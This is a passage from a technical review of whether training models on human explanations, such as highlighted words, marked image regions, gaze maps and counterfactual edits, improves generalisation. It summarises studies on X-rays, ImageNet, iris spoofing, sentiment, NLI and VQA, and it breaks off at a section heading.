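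The gains may also be overstated, because Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation data that had the same reversed correlation as the test data. A developer with no data from the new hospital couldn't choose settings this way.

The method of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did worst on the heart task, despite its success with digits. Its formula may be part of the reason. The method penalises the gradient of the summed log probabilities, which with two classes is proportional to 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of one class. Unlike GradMask's penalty, this one therefore vanishes when the two classes are equally likely, which is when a small change in the background could most easily change the prediction.

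*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) reports a similar gap between attribution placement and accuracy in X-ray models. Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks using radiologists' boxes marking 14 kinds of abnormality. In one network, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose from 0.060 to 0.403, but mean average precision, a measure of classification performance, fell slightly from 0.539 to 0.535. Mean average precision rose by 0.03 to 0.07 in the other three. They trained each network once per setting and tested it on familiar data, so the experiment doesn't show how the boxes would affect performance at another hospital.

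### Shortcuts that have no location

One explanation for the X-ray results is that the shortcut may be spread across the whole image. A person can draw around a grey square, but a scanner's noise, contrast or sharpness affects every pixel, including those inside the lungs.

Suppose one hospital's scanner adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, and another's adds noise with a standard deviation of 6. If a model can separate the noise from the anatomy, it can estimate the standard deviation σ from m pixels with a standard error of about σ/√(2m). For σ = 5 and 5,000 pixels inside the marked region, the standard error is about 0.05 grey levels. The scanners differ by 1 grey level, which is 20 times that error, so the model could identify the hospital even if everything outside the marked region were black.

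In this situation, a penalty could move all of the model's attributions into the lungs without removing the shortcut. That would explain why attributions can improve when generalisation doesn't. It doesn't explain ActDiff's result on pneumonia, where generalisation improved but the overlap fell. ActDiff may have weakened the shortcut in a way the attributions don't capture, or the attributions may not be faithful.

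People can still explain such a shortcut in words, even though they can't convey it by marking a region. For example, they could tell a researcher that graininess has nothing to do with pneumonia. The researcher could then vary the graininess at random during training, or collect images of both healthy and sick patients from each scanner.

### Photographs from other collections

Backgrounds are a more promising target, because they do have a location in the image. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) found a model that labelled a lemon as a golf ball because of the grass behind it, and another that labelled a bus as a snowplough because of the snow. Their models were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes words. All had already learned to classify photographs from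 ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes.

Chefer and colleagues trained seven of these models a little further on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, with the main object outlined. The loss was:

$$L = 0.8\,(2L_{\text{background}} + 0.3L_{\text{object}}) + 0.2L_{\text{class}}$$

The first term pushes attributions on the background towards 0. The second pushes attributions on the object towards 1, but has a lower weight so the model can still rely most on the most informative parts. The third makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts, which helps preserve its accuracy.

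The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with outlines drawn by people and with outlines from TokenCut, a program that finds objects without human labels.

| Test images | Human outlines | Automatic outlines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs of the same kind) | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A (natural photographs that are hard for models) | +5.8 | +6.1 |
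| ObjectNet (objects with varied backgrounds and angles) | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, sculptures and other renditions) | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains are largest for natural photographs and smallest for sketches, which often have no background. This fits the idea that the models had relied too much on backgrounds. Classes without any outlined images gained about as much as the others. Chefer and colleagues didn't use the unfamiliar datasets to choose their settings.

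These figures compare each model with its original version, so some of the change could come from the extra training rather than the outlines. Removing the background term helps show how much. For one model, this cut the gain on ImageNet-A from 8.1 points to 3.1 and the gain on ObjectNet from 7.1 to 4.6. For another, the gain fell from 4.3 to 0.3 on ImageNet-A and from 4.5 to 1.6 on ObjectNet. Reducing attention to the background therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the benefit.

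The results are good evidence that it helps to tell a model where the object is, but there is little reason to ask people to do this, since automatic outlines worked just as well. Medical images may be different, because finding the main object in an X-ray is much easier than finding the signs of a disease.

Some recent methods with "explanation" in their titles use no human explanations, or hardly any. *From Attribution to Action* (late 2025) uses a trained masking network to select the regions. It reports 96.6% accuracy on one unfamiliar collection of photographs, against 91.9% for the best alternative, but this isn't evidence about marks made by people.

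*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains a model on images with tiny changes designed to fool it. The method also matches the model's attributions to a guide, which is normally a greyscale copy of the image. In one additional test, Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale copies with guides labelled by people. The table shows accuracy on three unfamiliar collections.

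| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 28.1 | 34.7 | 48.0 |
| Greyscale guide | 38.2 | 39.0 | 46.6 |
| Greyscale guide, less noisy attributions | 40.5 | 44.5 | 50.2 |
| Human guide | 40.2 | 45.4 | 56.8 |

(The scores match those for models trained on a fourth collection, Caltech101, although the caption of the comparison names VOC2007 as the training set.)

Human guides improved accuracy by 2.0, 6.4 and 10.2 points over greyscale guides. On LabelMe and SUN09, however, a less noisy way of computing attributions gave about the same benefit without any human guides. Only the VOC2007 result suggests that human guides have a large advantage, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much that result varied between runs.

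### Unseen kinds of attack

Forgery detectors face another kind of change, because attackers can invent forgeries unlike any in the training data. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained models to tell real faces from synthetic ones and tested them on images from several other face generators. Their best new method raised the average AUC over ten runs from 0.602 to 0.651. The model that scored 0.602 had also learned from human marks, so this comparison does not show a gain over training on labels alone.

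That baseline came from *CYBORG* (2021), whose loss compares a map of the regions that support the correct label with a map of the regions people consider important. Piland and colleagues noticed that a region can support the correct and incorrect labels equally, in which case it looks important on the first map but has no effect on the decision. One of their methods subtracts the incorrect label's map from the correct label's map before comparing the result with the human map. Another matches the incorrect label's map to the inverse of the human map. Both methods reached 0.651.

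Their methods did little for the other tasks. On unseen kinds of attack against iris scanners, the AUC rose from 0.786 to 0.790 at best, far less than the standard deviation of about 0.09. On chest X-rays like those in the training data, it fell from 0.866 to 0.857 or lower. Every model in the comparison used human marks, so we can learn from the study which way of using them works best, but not whether they help at all.

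Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, included a label-only baseline. They trained iris-scanner models on all but one of seven kinds of attack or abnormal eye, then tested them on the missing kind, with 12 runs for each. They compared two kinds of human map, one drawn by hand and the other recorded by eye-tracking equipment while people examined the images.

The table shows the percentage of attacks the model accepted as real eyes when its threshold was set to reject 1% of real eyes. The gaze maps are the best of four versions. They cover only people's first impression of each image and leave out stray eye movements. The hand-drawn maps are the best of three versions, blurred to be as spread out as the gaze maps.

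| Unseen kind | Labels only | Hand-drawn maps | Gaze maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed iris | 55 | 64 | 19 |
| Artificial eye | 99 | 100 | 63 |
| Computer-generated iris | 98 | 99 | 84 |
| Textured contact lens | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| Diseased eye | 94 | 88 | 90 |
| Eye of a dead person | 83 | 87 | 89 |
| Printed iris with a textured lens | 23 | 25 | 39 |
| Average | 78 | 79 | 67 |

All four versions of the gaze maps lowered the average error, by 8 to 11 points, while all three versions of the maps people drew by hand raised it slightly. Dowling and colleagues suggest that drawing captures what people consciously decide to mark and misses subtle cues that their eyes pick up. The blurring makes it less likely that the difference comes only from how spread out the maps are. But the two kinds of map came from separate studies, so differences in the people or their instructions could also have contributed.

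The effect also varied widely between attacks. Gaze maps cut the error on printed irises by 36 points but raised it by 16 on printed irises with a textured lens. A developer can't know which kind of attack will come next. Even with the best maps, the models accepted two thirds of unseen attacks on average.

Dowling and colleagues also tried large pretrained image models without any human maps. DINOv3, the best on average, lowered the error by only one point overall, but by 18 points for the eyes of dead people and 13 for diseased eyes, where gaze maps helped little or did harm. It did much worse than the label-only baseline on both kinds of printed iris. Because DINOv3 and gaze maps have different weaknesses, a system that combined them might catch more attacks than either does alone.

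## Do human edits that change the correct answer transfer better?

To train on highlights or marked regions, researchers have to choose a penalty, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit. Counterfactual edits need no penalty. The difference between an input and its edited version shows what the label depends on, so the pair serves as an explanation by example.

One review that Kaushik and colleagues gave to crowd workers praised a "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" for its deep and realistic view. To make it negative, a worker replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", put scare quotes around words such as "deep" and "realistic", and added "who are they kidding?". The worker left the genre unchanged, so "thriller-drama" appears in both the positive and the negative version.

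In one inference example, the premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails, and to "The man wears bifocals", which is neutral because the premise doesn't say what kind of glasses he has.

Edits can cancel a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "horror" and 80 of them are negative. The log-odds that such a review is negative are ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If workers reverse the sentiment of all 100 and leave "horror" in place, the originals and edits together contain the word in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, and the log-odds are zero. This only works for words the workers leave alone, so it fails for scores like 7/10, which they change.

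### Results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues asked two workers to edit each of 2,500 IMDb reviews and kept one version at random, which left 1,707 pairs for training. Each edit took about five minutes. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, so a single edit shows one way to change the label but not everything the label depends on.

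The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear classifier: original | Linear classifier: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

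The linear classifier trained on original reviews did about as well as chance on edited ones. When trained only on edited reviews, it did poorly on original ones, because edited reviews contain the same shortcuts with the labels reversed. BERT relied on the shortcuts much less, so it had less to gain from training on both kinds. It scored lower on edited reviews after training on 19,000 original reviews than after training on 1,700 original and 1,700 edited ones, but a test on edited reviews favours a model that has trained on edits.

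Reviews and tweets from other sources are a fairer test. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In the table, "ordinary" means 3,400 original reviews and "with edits" means 1,700 originals plus their edited versions.

| Test data | Linear: ordinary | Linear: with edits | BERT: ordinary | BERT: with edits | BERT, balanced test: ordinary | BERT, balanced test: with edits |
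|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Tweets | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

In the first study, edits raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model, a more consistent benefit than highlights gave on the same kinds of data. The size of the gain is less certain, because scores on tweets can apparently move by several points for reasons unrelated to edits. In the follow-up, BERT scored 76.4% on tweets after training on 1,700 ordinary reviews and 72.6% after training on 3,400.

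The comparison also uses equal numbers of examples without accounting for the work needed to produce them. Editing 1,700 reviews takes about 140 hours, while collecting another 1,700 ordinary film reviews takes almost no work because reviewers supply the scores.

### A linear model and a test with noise

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues used a simple causal model to explain why edits might help. A hidden factor z influences two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ influences the label y:

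$$x_1 = bz + u_1 \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2 \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The u terms are independent random noise. In a review, x₁ could be the opinion words and x₂ the genre. If a linear model can measure x₁ exactly, it gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero. But suppose it only sees x₁ with added measurement error of variance s. If a, b, c and the variances of z and the u terms are all 1, the weights become:

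$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s} \qquad\qquad w_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With s = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. With s = 3, they are equal, because the genre now helps the model predict the opinion words. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data represents the opinion words imperfectly, which has much the same effect as measurement error.

An edit sets x₁ to a new value and leaves x₂ unchanged. In the original and edited reviews combined, x₂ is then unrelated to x₁ or y, so the weight on x₂ falls to zero even when the model measures x₁ badly.

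The model also implies that adding noise to the words people changed should make a classifier rely more on shortcuts and do worse on unfamiliar data. Adding noise to the other words should have the opposite effect, at least relative to accuracy on familiar data. To test this, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues replaced words in the 1,700 original training reviews with random ones, trained on the result, and repeated this five times.

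| Model and training text | IMDb (familiar) | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no noise | 87.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| Linear, noise in all the words people changed | 76.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Linear, noise in all other words | 78.0 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT, no noise | 87.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT, noise in all the words people changed | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
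| BERT, noise in all other words | 71.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

As predicted, the linear classifier lost about 10 points of accuracy on familiar reviews when all the words people had not chosen were replaced with noise, but it improved on all three unfamiliar datasets. When an attention-based model chose the words instead, noise in either the chosen words or the rest lowered accuracy on Yelp by 4 to 6 points, so people seem to have found something the automatic method missed.

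BERT fits the theory less well. Noise in the other words lowered its accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets by 14 to 18 points, about as much as on IMDb. BERT uses word order and context, which a review made mostly of random words lacks. Its accuracy rose by about 2 points on Amazon and Yelp but fell by about 2 on tweets when only 10% of the other words were replaced.

A similar test on inference pairs used highlights instead of edits. Adding noise to the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy on one half of the MNLI test from 75.6% to 53.3%, close to chance for two labels. Adding noise to the other words lowered it to 70.8%. Here too, the highlighted words mattered most, but removing the rest did not help on unfamiliar data.

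### No advantage on inference

For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to write four edited versions of each SNLI pair, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. The originals and edits together gave about 8,300 training pairs. BERT trained on these was 64.6% accurate on pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary SNLI pairs, its accuracy was lower, at 73.5% compared with 77.8%.

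Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same training sets and tested it on MNLI, which comes from other sources. They did 20 runs for each training set and used five different samples of ordinary pairs. Models trained on the set with edits did better than those trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

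They suggest that edits add less variety than new examples. The 8,300 ordinary pairs contained about 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the set with edits. They also cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If so, collecting edits has no obvious advantage.

Training with human edits made models more prone to one shortcut. Huang and colleagues tested models on pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained with edits did worse on these pairs than models trained on either set of unedited pairs.

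### How narrow edits can hide good evidence

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In their example, the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number is correct in both versions of every pair, so it looks as irrelevant to the label as "horror" does in the edited film reviews.

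Invented figures show how a narrow set of edits can lower accuracy on new data. Suppose an ordinary training set has 50 entailments, 25 contradictions with the wrong verb and 25 with the wrong number. A model has to check both the verb and the number to label every pair correctly. If the contradictions are replaced with 50 edits of the entailments that all change the verb, a model that checks only the verb is right on all 100 training pairs. On new data with the original mixture, that model misses every wrong number and scores 75%, while a model trained on the ordinary pairs can score 100%.

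Joshi and He proved that, for a linear model, editing too little of the reliable evidence can be worse than not editing at all. They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, where half of each set was edits of a single type. The columns show accuracy on each type of test edit, averaged over five seeds.

| Training pairs | Swapped words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed numbers | Changed negation | Deleted words |
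|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Swapped words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on swapped words helped with swapped words and lowered accuracy on every other type of edit. Training on insertions helped only with insertions and deletions, and lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type, did the least harm. The pattern was weaker on yes/no questions about a passage, where training on swapped words improved accuracy on all five types tested, so training on narrow edits is not always harmful.

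On MNLI, with the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy also rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. Sets with edits beat ordinary sets only when they had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Edits helped a stronger model less. In one comparison, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa had probably learned more in pretraining about the features that ordinary pairs reveal.

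The negation problem appeared here too. Workers often created contradictions by adding words like "not", which strengthened a shortcut already in SNLI. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training and 55.7% with edits.

The narrow-edit problem may also explain why edits worked better for film reviews. A worker can make a hypothesis false by changing one detail, but to make a positive review negative, they have to change most of the signs of the writer's opinion, so a single edit covers much of the reliable evidence.

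### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write edits cheaply and in large numbers, which might solve the problem of variety, but accuracy is still a problem. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts to change the prediction of a multilingual version of BERT. The models' English edits succeeded 87 to 92% of the time on topic classification, but only 43 to 51% of the time on inference. Some of the failures may be BERT's mistakes rather than bad edits. Training on the edits gave mixed results. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, report substantial gains when a model revises its edits in response to feedback.

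Edits can also target a known shortcut. In SNLI, 86% of the pairs with "is sleeping" in the hypothesis are contradictions. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, had GPT-5-mini keep such hypotheses and edit the premises, so that each phrase appeared equally often with conflicting labels. Training a small classifier on 14,631 of these edits, mixed with ordinary pairs, raised its consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. But the same editing process produced the test pairs, so the result is little evidence of how the classifier would do on text from other sources.

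Another approach is to give up minimal edits. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into simple statements, changes some of them and has a language model write a new text from the result. The paper reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, note that few studies have fine-tuned large language models on counterfactual edits. Their own experiment comes closest to testing this question on recent models. GPT-4o-mini edited passages to change the answer to a question, for example by replacing one person's name with another throughout. Small models then learned from a larger model's answers to between 16 and 256 questions, with edited passages used for either half of the questions or none.

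On three unfamiliar datasets, edits raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 53.4 to 54.5 for a T5 model and from 57.1 to 57.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The gains on familiar data were about twice as large, at 2.9 and 1.5 points. The baseline was weak because it used only the questions where the larger model was least sure of its answer, and Kehelella and Dutta show that training on such questions alone works badly. Ordinary questions chosen at random might have worked as well as the edits.

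No published study seems to compare human edits with an equal number of ordinary examples on the large language models of 2026. RoBERTa's results suggest that edits, at least narrow ones, may help less as pretraining improves. A large model could still learn a strong shortcut from its fine-tuning data, so the edits most worth testing are varied ones that break that shortcut.

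## Do the gains come from what the explanations say?

The usual account of gains like those of Joshi and colleagues is that highlights teach a model to rely on the words people marked. But training on explanations also gives a model an objective besides fitting the labels, and that alone may make it rely less on shortcuts. On this account, explanations act as a regulariser (anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely), and their content hardly matters.

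Researchers can compare the two accounts by training on meaningless explanations, such as highlights on random words. Let M be a model's score on a test. The share of the gain that survives the replacement is then:

$$r = \frac{M_{\text{meaningless}} - M_{\text{labels only}}}{M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{labels only}}}$$

The content account predicts that r will be near 0, and the regulariser account predicts that it will be near 1. It can also be negative, because bad explanations may make a model perform worse than it would with labels alone. When real explanations barely help, the denominator is close to zero, so r is not very informative.

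Some replacement explanations also still contain useful information. If researchers swap the written reasons for two film reviews, each reason is wrong for its new review but still discusses acting and plot. A model could learn from it what generally matters in film reviews, which it couldn't learn from random dictionary words.

### How a model can match highlights without relying on them

In the 15-seed experiment on film reviews described earlier, Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether guided models rely more on the marked words at all, which is a different part of the content account. Earlier studies had mostly checked this with the same attributions that the penalty had adjusted. Ferreira and colleagues guided one kind of attribution and checked the models with others.

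The check matters because attributions can be local or global. Top-layer attention is local, as it describes only one layer. By the time information reaches that layer, the layers below have mixed the words together, so the position that began as "dull" may mostly hold information about "horror". Global attributions follow the influence of each word through the whole network. One of the simplest is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Each layer also passes on a position's existing content, so rollout first averages the attention matrix A of each layer with the identity matrix I:

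$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

Suppose an annotator highlights only "dull" in "a dull horror film", and a model has two layers. In the lower layer, the position for "dull" gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to "horror", while the start-of-text marker attends only to itself. In the top layer, the marker attends only to the position for "dull". Top-layer attention therefore gives "dull" a score of 1 and "horror" a score of 0, which matches the highlight. Rollout gives "dull" 0.3 and "horror" 0.2, with the remaining 0.5 on the marker. So a model can satisfy a penalty on top-layer attention while still using "horror" in a lower layer. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss.

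Plausibility is the chance, in percent, that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so random attributions would score 50. The independent check in the table is DecompX-Classifier, a global method that follows each word's contribution through every part of the network and was among the most faithful methods tested. The plausibility scores are for familiar reviews, and the last three columns give macro F1.

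| Training | Guided plausibility, before and after | Independent plausibility | Short film reviews (familiar) | Long film reviews (Movies) | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 58.5 | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 |
| Penalty on rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.09 | 92.72 | 94.77 |
| Penalty on input times gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 | 94.13 | 91.11 | 94.72 |
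| Strict limit on top-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 |
| Strict limit on input times gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 |

The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled the plausibility of that attention, and F1 on the long reviews rose by 2.1 points. There is little other evidence that the model learned to rely on the marked words. The independent score did not move, and a layer-by-layer check found a change only in the top layer. Of the four other unguided attributions, three moved by 0.3 points or less. The fourth rose from 59.0 to 64.5, so the model's reliance may have shifted slightly.

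The penalty on rollout is also hard to fit with the content account. It barely changed any of the attributions, including rollout itself, yet F1 on the long reviews rose by 1.7 points. (This is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be chance.)

### What happens when the model has to use the marked words

An ordinary penalty lets training trade a worse match with the highlights for better labels. Ferreira and colleagues removed this option by setting a strict limit b on the explanation loss:

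$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss a model could reach when trained on that loss alone. With top-layer attention, the models met this limit too, but their independent score didn't change. With the two global attributions, the models relied more on the marked words, but F1 fell on every dataset. On the long film reviews, it fell to 89.56 with rollout and to 75.80 with input times gradient, where results varied widely between runs.

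Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the marked words does not seem to cause the gains. Their evidence strongly supports this for the gains from guiding attention, but it is weaker evidence that relying on marked words can't help. The limit was close to the strictest possible, and a moderate increase in reliance might have worked better. The shift was also mild, since the label-only model scored only three points lower on the long reviews and no lower on Yelp. In the earlier film example, a penalty lowers accuracy on a new site when the genre is still a good guide there. Something similar may have happened here, because the strict limit on rollout lowered scores by 3.3 points on familiar reviews but only 1.5 on the long reviews and 2.0 on Yelp.

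The highlights, which came from sentiment ratings, may also be poorer evidence than marks that people make to justify a label.

The drop in the number of very poor runs, mentioned earlier, could explain much of the average gain. Suppose 13 of the 15 label-only runs scored 92.7 on the long reviews and the other two scored 80.2. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the baseline's average and spread. If guidance only brought the two bad runs up to the level of the others, which a regulariser could easily do, the average would rise by about 1.7 points, most of the observed gain.

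Ferreira and colleagues compared each run's F1 on unfamiliar reviews with its F1 on familiar reviews and its plausibility on both. None of these three measures predicted which runs did best on unfamiliar reviews.

These results come from one pretrained model and one task, though Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks would probably give similar results because the weakness lies in the method. They had few unfamiliar reviews with highlights, and the long film reviews were too long for DecompX to process. The finding that reliance stayed the same therefore comes from the short reviews and 50 Yelp reviews, not from the dataset with the largest gain. They didn't train any models on random highlights, so their results count against one version of the content account but don't directly test the regulariser account.

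### Random regions in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested two methods, HINT and SCR, which penalise a model when its answer depends more on unimportant regions of the image than on important ones. HINT took the important regions from maps of where people looked for the answer, and SCR took them from people's written explanations. Both methods had already improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which answer frequencies differ between training and testing. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test.

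Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with two kinds of meaningless marks. One reversed the importance scores, so that the model had to use regions people had considered irrelevant, and the other assigned scores at random. They also tried a penalty that involves no regions at all. If p is the model's list of scores for all possible answers, y the correct list and ℓ the usual loss, the total is:

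$$L = \ell(p, y) + \lambda\,\ell(p, 0)$$

The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the score of the right answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs, with this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples.

| Training | Training data | Test data | Yes/no questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
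| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| SCR, random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| No regions, scores pushed to zero | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

Meaningless regions worked as well as human ones, and so did the penalty without regions. Drawing new random regions on every pass through the training data made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods make a model rely less on which answers were common in training. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where a model that stops favouring "no" does better on this test. Training accuracy also fell, as we'd expect from a regulariser. On a related dataset where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing, HINT and SCR with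 human regions both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

This is the clearest support for the regulariser account, and it comes from an out-of-distribution test. But regularisation can easily improve results on this test, because anything that weakens the model's tendency to give common answers will raise its score.

The total scores may also hide a small effect of what the explanations say. On open-ended questions, SCR was 1.6 points more accurate with human regions than with irrelevant ones, and 2.9 points more accurate than with random ones. Its higher accuracy on yes/no questions with irrelevant and random regions offset these differences in the totals. Shrestha and colleagues didn't test the differences for significance, and human regions improved on the label-only model by less than a point on open-ended questions.

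### When random regions do harm

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) responded with a method that uses the marks in four ways. The model learns to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, to be unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones, to give the unimportant regions low attributions, and to match its attributions to the human marks. The method was tested on three datasets, again with changed answer frequencies, and compared with a control that used random marks. The table gives accuracy on the unfamiliar test data.

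| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random regions hidden, no marks | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| VisFIS, real marks | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

Real marks helped on all three datasets and random marks hurt, so regularisation alone can't explain the gains. HINT barely improved accuracy here. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS gained 7.0 points on unfamiliar data but only 1.5 on familiar data, as we'd expect if the marks steer the model away from a shortcut.

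The model trained with random marks could be expected to do worse than the label-only model, though, because it learns to answer from regions that may not contain the answer and to be unsure when it sees regions that do. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison, because hiding random regions regularises the model without needing any marks. Hiding random regions accounts for about a third of the gain on CLEVR-XAI, a quarter on VQA-HAT and none on GQA.

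Only VQA-HAT uses marks that people made while answering the questions. A program generated the images and marks in CLEVR-XAI, and the marks in GQA come from the program behind each question. The human marks on VQA-HAT added 1.9 points over hiding random regions. The benefit shrank with a stronger model, whose score rose from 73.8% to 74.8% on the unfamiliar CLEVR-XAI questions.

Ying and colleagues also examined four million predictions to see when a plausible attribution goes with a correct answer. Among the most faithful attributions, answers were right about 90% of the time when the attribution closely matched the human marks, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. Plausibility made almost no difference to accuracy among unfaithful attributions. This fits the results on film reviews, where guided top-layer attention became plausible without showing what the model used.

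But on CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS had the highest accuracy and a plausibility score of 22.7, lower than the label-only model's 28.8. The content of the explanations evidently mattered, since random marks did much worse, but it didn't work by making the model's attributions look more human overall. Viviano and colleagues likewise found that some X-ray models generalised better even though their attributions were no better placed. Plausibility is therefore a poor test of whether the content of explanations had an effect.

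In Ying and colleagues' study, plausibility didn't help predict accuracy on unfamiliar data either, and neither did tests of whether the model used the right regions. Accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on unfamiliar data, and adding those tests lowered the correlation slightly. Ferreira and colleagues found no relationship between the two accuracies among their runs, perhaps because the runs all had nearly the same accuracy on familiar reviews.

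### Random words in place of written explanations

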